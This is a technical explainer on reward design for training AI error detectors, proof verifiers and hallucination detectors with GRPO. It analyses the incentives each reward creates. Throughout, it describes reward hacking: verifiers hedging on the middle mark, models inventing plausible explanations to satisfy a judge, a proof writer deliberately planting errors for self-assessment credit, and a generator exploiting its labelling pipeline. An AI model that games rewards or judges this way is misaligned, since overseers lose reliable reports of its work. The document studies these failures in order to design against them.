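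Because GRPO reinforces whole answers, a verdict reward also reinforces false explanations when the verdict is correct. Suppose a model gives eight answers about a flawed function. One identifies the right cause, two give false causes and five report no flaw. Under a verdict reward, the three answers that report a flaw each get an advantage of +1.29. Under a root-cause reward, the answer with the correct explanation gets +2.65, and the two with false explanations get −0.38, the same as the answers that reported no flaw.

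The root-cause reward's main drawback is that it is harder to earn. If 15 in 400 answers have the right cause and the rate is the same for every function, only 26% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct cause, whereas 97% contain at least one flag. Supervised training beforehand makes correct explanations more common, which may be why the root-cause reward still improved the detector in the four-reward comparison.

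The two rewards also treat the patched functions differently. If a detector reports an unrelated flaw in the original and nothing in the patched version, the verdict reward gives it full marks on both, while the root-cause reward gives it full marks only on the patched version. If the detector finds the real flaw in the original and reports something unrelated in the patched version, the root-cause reward gives it full marks on both, because its rule for patched code is lenient.

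Under that rule, the detector gets the same reward for inventing a flaw in patched code as for calling the code clean, so the reward doesn't discourage these false alarms. Li and colleagues use the same rule in their tests, so their scores can't show whether the trained detector raises more of them.

### A verifier that could invent its reasons

Shao and colleagues ran into the same problem with their proof verifier, and responded by training a second model to check its explanations. They proceeded as follows:

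1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a language model write and refine solutions. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. They trained the verifier with GRPO. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, the closeness of its mark to the expert's, multiplied by a format check that is 1 or 0.
3. They recognised that a verifier could invent every issue in a flawed proof and still earn full reward by giving the right mark.
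4. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and rates the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. They continued training the verifier with its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. They also trained it on the rating task itself, so that one model could do both jobs.

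The rating depends mainly on whether the reported issues exist. An analysis gets 0 if all of its issues are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly expressed or its mark doesn't fit the issues it lists. An analysis that finds no issues counts as reasonable even when the proof has obvious errors. The meta-verifier therefore only has to check claims, which Shao and colleagues consider easier than finding errors from scratch.

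The rating penalises invented issues but never a miss, so it makes the verifier more reluctant to criticise a proof. Suppose the verifier thinks a proof is either fatally flawed, with probability p, or perfect. Let r be the chance that the issue it names is real if the proof is flawed. A mark of 1 with no issues earns 1 − p on average. A mark of 0 earns p without the meta-verifier but only pr with it, because an invented issue now reduces the reward to zero. The threshold for giving a mark of 0 therefore rises from 0.5 to

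$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

This is the same threshold as for a strict type reward, except that the accuracy of the explanation replaces the accuracy of the type. If the verifier names a real issue half the time, it should reject a proof only when it is at least 67% sure that the proof is flawed.

The detector is even less likely to report minor errors. If the expert's mark is 0.5, a detector that calls the proof perfect still earns 0.5. If it gives the right mark but cites one real issue and one invented one, it earns at most 0.5, and if it cites only an invented issue, it earns nothing.

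The verifier doesn't seem to have become much worse at marking. On held-out proofs, the average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate as before. A verifier could also raise its average rating by reporting fewer issues, but if it had simply stopped looking for them, its marks would probably have become less accurate. Still, it could have missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms without changing its overall accuracy, and Shao and colleagues don't report the two separately.

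The rise in quality is weaker evidence, because the rating came from the meta-verifier, whose output was also part of the reward. Training should raise the rating whether the explanations become more truthful or only more convincing. Having mathematicians rate explanations from before and after training would show which had happened.

### Paying a proof writer to admit its errors

Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to train their proof writer to assess its own work honestly. The writer produces a proof, followed by an analysis and a mark in the verifier's format. The verifier's mark for the proof counts for 0.76 of the reward. The remaining 0.24 is for the self-assessment, which is scored by multiplying the closeness of the two marks by the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis.

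The writer earns 0.24 for a fatally flawed proof if it describes the flaw accurately, and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. It earns 1 for a perfect proof that it recognises as perfect. The writer therefore gains by admitting an error it can't fix, but gains more by fixing an error when it can.

The reward could still favour a deliberately bad proof on very hard problems. Suppose a real attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and when it fails, the writer can describe the flaw correctly half the time. After a real attempt, the writer earns 0.05 on average by claiming that the proof is perfect and 0.15 by reporting a fatal flaw. Planting an obvious error and describing it earns 0.24. Shao and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and the incentive disappears once the writer has a reasonable chance of success. Some confidence rewards similarly encourage deliberately wrong answers.

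### The middle mark as a safe guess

A verifier that can't tell how good a proof is can still do fairly well under the distance reward by always answering 0.5. If the three marks are equally likely, this earns (0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67 on average, while always answering 0 or always answering 1 earns (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Answering 0.5 also never earns less than 0.5. A verifier that reads the proof and gets the mark right 60% of the time, is off by one step 20% of the time and by two steps 20% of the time averages 0.7, barely better than always answering 0.5.

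Two alternatives are a squared-distance reward, 1 − (s′ − s)², and an exact-match reward, which is 1 for the right mark and 0 for any other. The table shows the best answer under each reward for three beliefs about a proof, with that answer's average reward in brackets.

| Probability of marks 0, 0.5 and 1 | Distance | Squared distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.5 (0.67) | 0.5 (0.83) | Any (0.33) |
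| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.5 (0.55) | 0.5 (0.78) | 0 or 1 (0.45) |
| 40%, 0%, 60% | 1 (0.60) | 0.5 (0.75) | 1 (0.60) |

The expected distance reward is highest when the verifier answers with the median of its beliefs, so the middle mark is best whenever neither extreme is more than 50% likely. In the second row, the verifier should answer 0.5 even though that mark is only 10% likely to be right.

Squaring the distance makes hedging more attractive, because it reduces the penalty for being off by one step from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the penalty for two steps at 1. The best answer is the mark closest to the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probabilities the verifier assigns them. In the last row, that is a mark to which the verifier assigns zero probability. If only 0 and 1 could be correct, the verifier should give one of them only when it assigns that mark a probability above 75%,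 and otherwise give 0.5. Unlike the Brier score, this squared penalty doesn't encourage honesty, because the verifier has to choose from three marks.

Rewarding only exact matches removes the incentive to hedge, because the most probable mark then has the highest average reward. But calling a fatally flawed proof perfect is then penalised no more than calling it slightly flawed, and a group has nothing to learn from if every sampled mark is wrong. A designer who mainly wants to prevent hedging could instead reduce the reward for being off by one step from 0.5 to, for example, 0.25. With equal beliefs, the average rewards would then be closer together, at 0.5 for the middle mark and 0.42 for either extreme. The verifier in the second row would get an average reward of 0.33 for answering 0.5 and 0.48 for choosing an extreme.

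Meta-verification changes the clueless verifier's safe guess from 0.5 to full marks with no issues listed. A mark of 0.5 now needs a real issue to justify it. If the verifier invents an issue, it earns nothing. If it gives 0.5 without listing an issue, the mark doesn't fit the analysis, so the rating is 0.5 and the average reward falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If it gives full marks and lists no issues, the rating is 1 and the average reward stays at 0.5.

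The middle mark would remain the better guess only if the verifier could name an issue that the meta-verifier accepts more than 75% of the time. It might manage this by pointing to small omissions, because few written proofs justify every step. Shao and colleagues don't publish how often their verifier gives each mark, so it isn't clear whether it learned either kind of guessing.

The meta-verifier could learn the same hedge, because Shao and colleagues trained it with the same distance reward on the same three values. If it rated every analysis 0.5, GRPO's division would cancel the rating and meta-verification would have no effect.

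### Half credit for a bad reason

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, use a more lenient reward for explanations. They built a test of university-level proof writing and proof checking, and trained a verifier to score the proofs. Mathematicians annotated the training proofs, recording the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, such as a sign error that a small correction would fix. They read each proof through because a trivial slip often comes before the error that invalidates the argument.

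During training, a judge model compares the verifier's report with the mathematicians' notes and assigns one of four rewards:

- **1:** the verifier correctly accepts a sound proof, or finds all the relevant errors in a faulty one without adding any important false ones.
- **0.75:** it rejects a faulty proof and finds the first fatal error, but misses some smaller errors or adds a few minor false ones.
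- **0.5:** it rejects a faulty proof for reasons that mostly don't match the notes.
- **0:** its verdict is wrong.

The next table uses a proof with one fatal error to compare this reward with the two versions that Shao and colleagues used. The verifier gives the right mark in every row except the last.

| Verifier's report | Mark only | Mark × meta-verifier | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
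| The real error and a minor invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Invented errors only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving half credit for rejecting a faulty proof for the wrong reason reduces the verifier's incentive to accept proofs that are probably faulty. If it finds the real error in half the faulty proofs it rejects, its average reward for those rejections is 0.75, compared with 0.5 without partial credit. Rejecting a proof then has the higher expected reward when the probability that it is faulty exceeds 57%, rather than 67%. The reward also still favors correct explanations among reports with the right verdict. If four sampled reports all reject a faulty proof and only one finds the real error, that report has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. A reward based only on the verdict would give all four the same score, so the verifier would learn nothing from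 them.

Under this reward, a proof with only a recoverable error counts as faulty, so a verifier that accepts a sound argument with a notation slip earns 0. In Shao and colleagues' scheme, a verifier that gave full marks to a proof with a minor error would still earn 0.5.

Kong and colleagues compared the four-level reward with a verdict-only reward on 94 proofs held out from training. The table gives three measures based only on verdicts: the share of sound proofs the verifier accepted, the share of faulty proofs it rejected, and the harmonic mean of the two.

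| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Faulty proofs rejected | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Four-level reward | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| Four-level reward, more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| The same, plus repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |

Grading the explanation improved the verdicts slightly, even though the other reward trained the verdict directly. The difference in faulty proofs rejected is 4.8 percentage points, or fewer than five of the 94 proofs, and Kong and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. They also don't report the quality of the explanations in this comparison, so we can't tell how much grading the explanations improved them.

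The training data made a larger difference. Most of the annotated proofs were faulty, and under both rewards the verifier became about ten points less likely to accept a sound one. Adding more difficult proofs made this worse. Kong and colleagues then had models repair faulty proofs using the mathematicians' corrections, which added about 1,200 sound examples. The harmonic mean rose by almost 13 points. Even when good explanations are rewarded, the proportion of faulty proofs in the training data still affects how readily the verifier reports an error.

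They also tested 11 existing models on 888 proofs and found a smaller gap between verdicts and explanations than Li and colleagues had found in Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the faulty proofs. Its result fell to 55.1 when four-level scores replaced plain verdicts, an average of about 0.75 for each correct rejection. That average is consistent with bad reasons in anywhere from none to half of the rejections. Across all the models, the result for faulty proofs fell by 12.3 points when explanations counted.

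When GPT-5.5 rejected sound proofs, the issue it reported usually existed but was minor. Kong and colleagues examined 95 such rejections and attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. A judge that checks only whether the reported issue exists would accept many of these rejections, so it also has to check whether the issue matters.

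### When the judge is the weak point

All of these rewards depend on a model that judges explanations. Training reinforces whatever that model accepts, so the detector could learn to produce explanations the judge accepts instead of finding errors.

Li and colleagues tested three judges before choosing one. They checked each judge's decisions on 400 answers by Qwen3-4B about flawed functions:

| Judge | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
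|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59 | 14.75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 1.25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.25% |

GPT-4.1 mini's only mistakes were accepting false explanations as correct, mostly when the answer named the right vulnerability type or a similar one but gave faulty reasoning. The other two models occasionally made different mistakes, such as overlooking a vulnerability that the answer explicitly reported. Li and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B because the smaller version often repeated itself.

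An error rate of 14.75% is too high here because correct explanations are so rare. If these 400 answers resembled those in the audit, about 15 explained the flaw correctly, so a judge that rejected everything would make only about 15 mistakes. GPT-4.1 mini would accept those 15 along with 59 of the 123 false explanations. About 80% of the answers it rewarded would then have false explanations, compared with 89% under a plain verdict reward. Accepting about half of the false explanations is, on average, like giving each one a credit of 0.5.

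The same caution applies to the judge that Kong and colleagues used, which was also GPT-OSS-120B. It agreed with experts on 96.7% of its assessments, but the number of its mistakes that favour false explanations matters more for training.

A judge may become less accurate during training because the detector's answers change. If the judge accepts one style of false explanation, training makes that style more common. Li and colleagues checked for this by having a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, score the trained detector's answers. The detector got 20.89% of the flawed-and-patched pairs right according to the new judge and 21.08% according to the judge used in training. Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

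This is good evidence that the detector hadn't learned a quirk of its own judge. It is weaker evidence against explanations that would mislead any language model, since both judges may find the same false arguments convincing. Li and colleagues' manual check doesn't rule out such explanations either, because it covered answers from the model before training.

None of these three projects reports a detector that learned to fool its judge. Kong and colleagues measured the verdicts in their comparison against the mathematicians' annotations, so a lenient judge couldn't have inflated the results. The 0.96 rating for Shao and colleagues' verifier is the most open to this objection.

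Their meta-verifier's task is also the hardest, because it has no reference answer. Li and colleagues give their judge the patch and the public description of the flaw, and Kong and colleagues give theirs the mathematicians' notes. Comparing an explanation with a known answer is easier than deciding whether it is true, but a judge that follows the notes has to treat a real error as false if the mathematicians missed it.

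A short program can score part of the explanation without a judge. VulAgentRL, for example, bases its evidence credit on the overlap between the code the detector cites and the reference code, so persuasive wording doesn't affect it. But the overlap shows only that the detector cited the right code. A detector could cite the multiplication in `load_table` and still explain the bug there incorrectly.

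If a judge is necessary, the designer can test it on GPT-4.1 mini's most common mistake by writing answers that name the right type and line but give a false cause. The designer should repeat the test during training with the detector's highest-scoring answers and have a person check them, because training makes those answers more common.

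## Errors that are hard to find or missing from the labels

A detector might never learn to report the integer overflow in `load_table` for any of three reasons. It may mention the overflow so rarely that training has almost nothing to reinforce. The reward may depend on test runs with small counts, in which the multiplication never wraps around. Or the person who labelled the function may have noticed only the missing null check, so a correct report of the overflow counts as a false positive.

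More samples or hints help when the detector rarely finds an error, but they do nothing if the error has no effect on the reward. If the labels omit the error, extra samples or hints only lead the detector to report it more often, and the reward penalises those correct reports.

### Dropping the easiest and hardest items

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores, so dropping the items most likely to produce such groups seems to save compute without harming training. Li and colleagues tested this on their vulnerability detector. Before reinforcement learning, they had the supervised model answer each pair of flawed and patched functions eight times, then dropped the pairs it got right every time or never.

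They then trained on the full and the filtered data in three orders: random, easy to hard, and easy to hard with each flawed function in the same batch as its patched version.

| Data | Order | Pairs right | Right at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random | 18.77% | 42.43% |
| Full | Easy to hard | 18.78% | 41.42% |
| Full | Easy to hard, twins together | 18.90% | 41.32% |
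| Filtered | Random | 16.02% | 36.35% |
| Filtered | Easy to hard | 15.71% | 35.23% |
| Filtered | Easy to hard, twins together | 17.07% | 38.88% |

With items in random order, filtering lowered the success rate by 2.75 points. The filter discards useful items because it evaluates functions in pairs, whereas GRPO scores each function separately. Suppose the detector finds the flaw in the flawed function 10% of the time and clears the patched one 90% of the time. It gets both right 9% of the time, so there is a 47% chance that it fails all eight attempts at the pair and the filter drops it. Yet a group of eight answers to either function would contain both right and wrong answers 57% of the time. The filter is also based on what the model could do before training, and some items the model never solved then might have become learnable later.

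Ordering the items from easy to hard made almost no difference. Li and colleagues explain that most of their items are very hard, so there are few correct answers to reinforce later in training.

Keeping twins together helped by about one point over random order on the filtered data. On the full data, the gain was only 0.13 points, or roughly one of the 985 test pairs, and the share of pairs solved at least once in eight attempts fell. If the effect is real, it may occur because an update that makes the detector flag more on a flawed function partly cancels one that makes it flag less on the twin, leaving whatever differs between the two.

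The amount of supervised training before GRPO also affects whether the detector ever samples a rare finding. Starting GRPO after five passes through the supervised data instead of three lowered the success rate by 9.1% in relative terms. Li and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2024-46769, the kernel flaw whose discovery depends on knowing that a string-building function can return NULL. GRPO produced a detector that found the flaw when it started after three passes, but after five the detector's answers had become too uniform for it to do so.

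### Hints from a teacher that has the answer

When every sampled answer misses the error, a designer can also give the detector help during training. *SOPO* does this for hallucinated passages, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a larger teacher whose weights stay fixed:

1. The student marks the unsupported passages, and the scorer computes its span F1.
2. If the score is below 0.6, the teacher may write a hint (the probability is set at 0.6). The teacher has the correct spans but must not reveal them. It points to the first faulty step in the student's reasoning and asks a question that leads back to the source.
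3. The student tries again, for up to six turns in total.
4. The reward is the average F1 over the turns, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for each extra turn.

If all eight students in a group score 0 on their first attempt, the group provides no training signal without hints. But if a hint raises one student's score to 0.8 on the second attempt, that student receives a reward of 0.8 × (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.32 and a positive advantage.

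The averaging and the deduction discourage students from relying on hints. A student that deliberately fails and then gets everything right earns 0.4, less than for a single attempt that scores 0.5. A second attempt raises the reward only if it scores at least 1.5 times as much as the first.

In testing, the student works alone and answers once. Its span F1 averaged 63.3 over ten test runs on RAGTruth, compared with 59.5 for plain GRPO and 59.8 for the class-aware correction that Su and colleagues introduced. Training took 19% more computation, but an earlier checkpoint that had used about as much as the GRPO run still scored 63.0. Each method was trained only once, so the repeated tests don't show how much the results would vary with retraining. With an older 8-billion-parameter student, the gain was much smaller, from 60.6 to 61.0.

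The most striking result was in one band of very short passages, where F1 rose from 0.31 with GRPO to 0.56. But this band covers only half a percent of the cases, at most 14 of the 2,700 test texts. Hints made little difference for the shortest passages, which are mainly wrong numbers and dates.

The paper also tried hints that could reveal parts of the answer. The student's final training reward was almost the same, but its test score fell to 61.7. A second comparison removed the interaction. The same teacher was given the correct spans and wrote explanations, which the student learned to reproduce through supervised training. That student scored 50.1, well below the ordinary supervised baseline's 58.7.

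Li and colleagues found the same problem in code. They trained one detector on explanations that a teacher wrote after seeing the patch, and a second on explanations that the teacher wrote unaided and a judge accepted. The second detector got three times as many pairs right. The first had learned to cite vulnerability records and types that were unrelated to the code. In both projects, the teacher's explanations relied on information that the student wouldn't have, so imitating them taught the student to state conclusions it couldn't derive. Hints avoid this because GRPO reinforces reasoning that the student produced itself.

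### Extra weight where the majority is wrong

Some errors are hard to find because the wrong answer is also the most common one. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) work with models that practise on mathematics problems without known answers. Such a model can treat its own most common answer as correct, but if most samples share a mistake, training reinforces it. They therefore train a separate detector on a small labelled set to judge candidate solutions and overrule the majority when necessary.

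A detector could do well on that labelled set by approving popular answers and rejecting the rest. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues give more weight to the cases where popularity is misleading. These are the figures for one of their detectors:

| Candidate solution | Number | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, correct | 1,621 | 0.28 | 12.5% |
| Most common answer, wrong | 440 | 3.11 | 37.5% |
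| Less common answer, correct | 153 | 8.94 | 37.5% |
| Less common answer, wrong | 1,434 | 0.32 | 12.5% |

Judging by popularity alone gives the right verdict on 84% of the candidates, but those candidates carry only 25% of the weight. Correct and wrong solutions still each carry half the weight, so the weighting doesn't bias the detector towards accepting or rejecting.

Shen and colleagues apply the weight after GRPO has normalised the rewards. All the answers in a group are about the same candidate, so they have the same weight. If the rewards were multiplied by that weight before normalisation, the division in that step would cancel it. Applied afterwards, a weight of 8.94 raises an advantage of +1.73 to +15.5.

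*SOPO* argues for scaling before normalisation instead, because scaling afterwards stops the advantages in a group from averaging zero. It reports a run in which the reward fell sharply as a result. This problem occurs when the factor differs between answers in the same group, as it does with *SOPO*'s deduction for extra turns. But *SOPO* is wrong to include the class-aware correction in this criticism. That correction uses the same factor for every answer to a given text, and numbers that average zero still average zero after multiplication by a constant.

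Training made the detector much better at rejecting popular mistakes. On one set of answers to competition problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 52.1% to 18.4%, while the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 4.9% to 9.6%. In all nine comparisons, models trained with the detector's help did better than models that followed the majority. However, none of the runs left out the weights, so the weights may have contributed little to these gains.

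### Errors with no effect on the reward

Finding an error more often doesn't help if the reward is the same with or without the error. In *Reward Blindness*, Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) study this in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. The usual reward is 1 if the query returns the right result and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is how many female students are enrolled, and the model's query joins a table of courses that it doesn't need. The count is still right, so the query gets a reward of 1, although it is slower and more likely to break when the database changes.

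They measure how strongly a reward R responds to an error type e by comparing the average reward with and without the error:

$$\text{sensitivity}(R, e) = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\bigr|$$

Their theorem covers the case where sensitivity is zero. Advantages measure reward relative to the average, so in this case the average advantage is zero both for queries with the error and for queries without it. Training therefore has no systematic tendency to remove the error. The error can still become rarer or more common by chance, or because it tends to occur alongside something that does affect the reward.

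Simulated GRPO runs show the effect. The "model" in them is just two adjustable probabilities, one for a wrong filter condition (initially 30%) and one for a bad join (initially 20%). When bad joins never changed the result, the reward for correct results left their rate at 20% after 2,000 steps, while wrong filters fell to 0.4%. Nair and colleagues then let 30% of bad joins change the result and compared three rewards after 500 steps:

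| Reward | Bad joins remaining |
|---|---|
| Correct result only | 5.4% |
| Half for the result, half for passing error checks | 2.1% |
| The same, with unreliable checks | 3.3% |

The unreliable checks missed 10% of errors and wrongly flagged 20% of queries without one, so only about half of the bad joins they reported were real. They still worked because their mistakes were random. The average penalty was 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for a bad join and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for a good one. The difference of 0.175 is 70% of the 0.25 that perfect checks would give, so the reward still favored good joins, but less strongly.

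Real checks tend to fail in the same way each time, so a language model could learn which bad joins a check always misses. Two adjustable probabilities can't represent this. To protect against false alarms, Nair and colleagues suggest basing at least half of the reward on the result itself. Then a correct query can't score below an incorrect one, even if every check wrongly flags it.

An error missing from the labels can make a detector lose reward for a correct report. Suppose a designer labels functions by running tests, and a version of `load_table` has only the integer overflow. The tests use ordinary counts, so the function passes them all and is labeled clean. A model that writes this code loses no reward, but a detector that reports the overflow is penalized for a false positive. Adding a test with a count of 268,435,457 would correct both rewards.

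### Real errors that count as false positives

Labels can omit errors for many other reasons, such as a tired annotator or a patch that fixed only one of two flaws. The effect on a detector follows from a small change to the reporting threshold. Let p be the probability that a reported error is real, and u the probability that the labels omit it if it is. The report then matches a label with probability p(1 − u). If a match earns 1 and anything else costs c, reporting the error pays when

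$$p > \frac{c}{(1 + c)(1 - u)}$$

If the item is labeled clean and an empty report would have earned a reward of k, then c + k replaces c. The table gives the threshold for a small and a large penalty.

| Share of real errors missing from the labels | Penalty 0.25 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 63% |
| 40% | 33% | 83% |
| 60% | 50% | Never report |

With a penalty of 1, a detector that is certain of an error should still stay silent if the labels omit more than half of such errors. The share omitted varies by type, so the detector learns which errors annotators tend to notice. If they record 90% of missing null checks but only 40% of integer overflows, the detector should report a missing null check when it is at least 56% sure and never report an overflow.

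GRPO makes this worse for rare findings. Suppose `load_table` has an overflow that the labels omit, and one of eight answers reports it. The seven empty reports earn 1 and the correct report earns 0, so the correct report gets an advantage of −2.65. If four of the eight had reported the overflow, each of those four would have gotten an advantage of only −1. The errors that annotators overlook are often the ones the detector rarely finds, so GRPO most strongly discourages the detector's most valuable reports.

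### Ignoring unlabelled reports or checking them

The simplest remedy is not to penalise reports that can't be checked against the labels, as in the lenient rule that Li and colleagues use for patched functions. In the flawed version of a function, a report that misses the known flaw but names another earns −1, the same as calling the code safe. Reporting an unlabelled flaw therefore doesn't affect the reward in either version, whether the flaw is real or invented.

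Shao and colleagues instead try to find out whether an unlabelled report is true. Their automatic labelling of proofs, which eventually replaced the human experts, works as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports an issue, several runs of the meta-verifier check whether the issue is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
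3. The pipeline looks at the analyses that gave the proof its lowest mark. If enough of these are valid, the proof gets that mark.
4. If no analysis reports a valid issue, the proof gets full marks. In all other cases, the pipeline discards the proof or sends it to experts.

This uses the verifier's rare successes instead of suppressing them. Suppose there are 64 analyses, two valid reports are enough to mark a proof as flawed, and the meta-verifier confirms 90% of real issues and 10% of invented ones. If the analyses are independent and agree on the mark, the outcomes are:

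| Proof | Labelled perfect | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that 10% of analyses find | 0.2% | 1.5% | 98.2% |
| Flaw that 1% of analyses find | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Sound, but 5% of analyses invent an issue | 73% | 23% | 4% |

Even when a single analysis would usually miss a flaw, the labels almost always reflect it. But for the hardest flaws, the pipeline more often labels the proof perfect, and the next verifier then loses reward for finding the flaw. The meta-verifier can't prevent this, because it examines only reported issues. More analyses would help if the verifier had some chance of finding the flaw each time, but not if it always missed it.

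Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks. This suggests that the labels are reliable for ordinary proofs, but experts can also miss the rarest flaws.

### When every check has to agree

A designer can also repeat the check without a meta-verifier and combine the verdicts with a rule. Kong and colleagues use a strict rule in AdvancedMathBench, accepting a proof only if it passes all eight checks. The next table compares this rule with a majority vote, assuming the checks are independent.

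| Proof | One check accepts | Majority accepts | All eight accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that 70% of checks find | 30% | 6% | Under 0.01% |
| Flaw that 10% of checks find | 90% | 99.5% | 43% |
| Sound, with a 10% chance of a false alarm per check | 90% | 99.5% | 43% |

A majority vote works well for easy flaws, but makes a hard one more likely to pass than a single check would. Accepting a proof only if all eight checks pass it catches the hard flaw 57% of the time, but also rejects 57% of sound proofs when each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm. The last two rows are identical because a real flaw that few checks find produces the same vote counts as a false alarm that few checks raise. Telling them apart requires examining the objection itself.

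False alarms may also be more common on certain proofs, such as those with the conventional omissions that GPT-5.5 treated as errors. If a checker flags a particular omission 20% of the time, a sound proof that contains it passes all eight checks only 17% of the time.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the verdict is used. Shao and colleagues use as many as 64 checks when they search for a proof of a very hard problem, and stop the search early only if a proof passes them all. Even a 5% chance of a false alarm per check would stop 96% of sound proofs from passing. But the search can revise a rejected proof or try another, so a false alarm mostly wastes computing time. If the same verdict were used as a training label, it would train the next verifier to reject sound arguments.

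### Planting errors

Another way to get labels for hard-to-find errors is to insert the errors deliberately. Deleting the null check from the patched `load_table` produces a flawed function, a matching version without that flaw, and a label that is certainly right about the deleted check. The code may still contain other errors that were already there and that the label misses.

In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of code. Human trainers inserted bugs into code by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what the critiques should find. But people had to invent every bug, which limits how many items this approach can supply.

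*Hallucination Self-Play* trains a model to plant the errors instead. A generator and a detector start from the same base model. The generator reads a question and its source documents and writes an answer containing a hallucination. The detector judges that answer ten times, and the generator's reward is 1 minus the share of correct detections, or 0 if the detector never catches the hallucination. Training then switches to the detector, which learns from the generator's latest answers while the generator stays fixed.

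The zero is meant to stop the generator from writing hallucinations that are too hard to learn from. With ten judgements, a hallucination that the detector catches with probability a gets an average reward of 1 − a − (1 − a)¹⁰. This average is highest, at about 0.70, when a is 23%. At that rate, a group of eight answers from the detector would contain both right and wrong verdicts 87% of the time. The generator therefore gets the most reward for errors that the detector usually misses but can still learn to find.

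The generator also learned to exploit the pipeline's practice of labelling everything it writes as hallucinated. It could write a faithful answer, which the detector would usually and correctly accept. If the detector raised a false alarm in one of ten judgements, the generator earned a reward of 0.9. The faithful answer would then enter the detector's training data as a hallucination, and the detector would earn reward for repeating its false alarm.

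To prevent this, *Hallucination Self-Play* rewards the generator only if its answer leaves out the known correct answer to the question or names something, such as a person or place, that appears in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then learned to refuse or write something meaningless, since such responses also leave out the correct answer. The final reward is −1 for these responses, which keyword rules and a model identify.

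The tests still miss some errors. Suppose a document describes two engineers, and the generator gives the correct main answer but credits one engineer with the other's work. The response contains the known answer and introduces no new names, so neither test catches the error and the generator earns no reward. Detectors most need practice on subtle errors like this, but the reward steers the generator towards wrong main answers and unfamiliar names. The detector could learn to look for those and do worse on the mistakes that models make without being asked to. A designer can check for this by comparing how often the detector finds planted errors with how often it finds naturally occurring ones that people have labelled.
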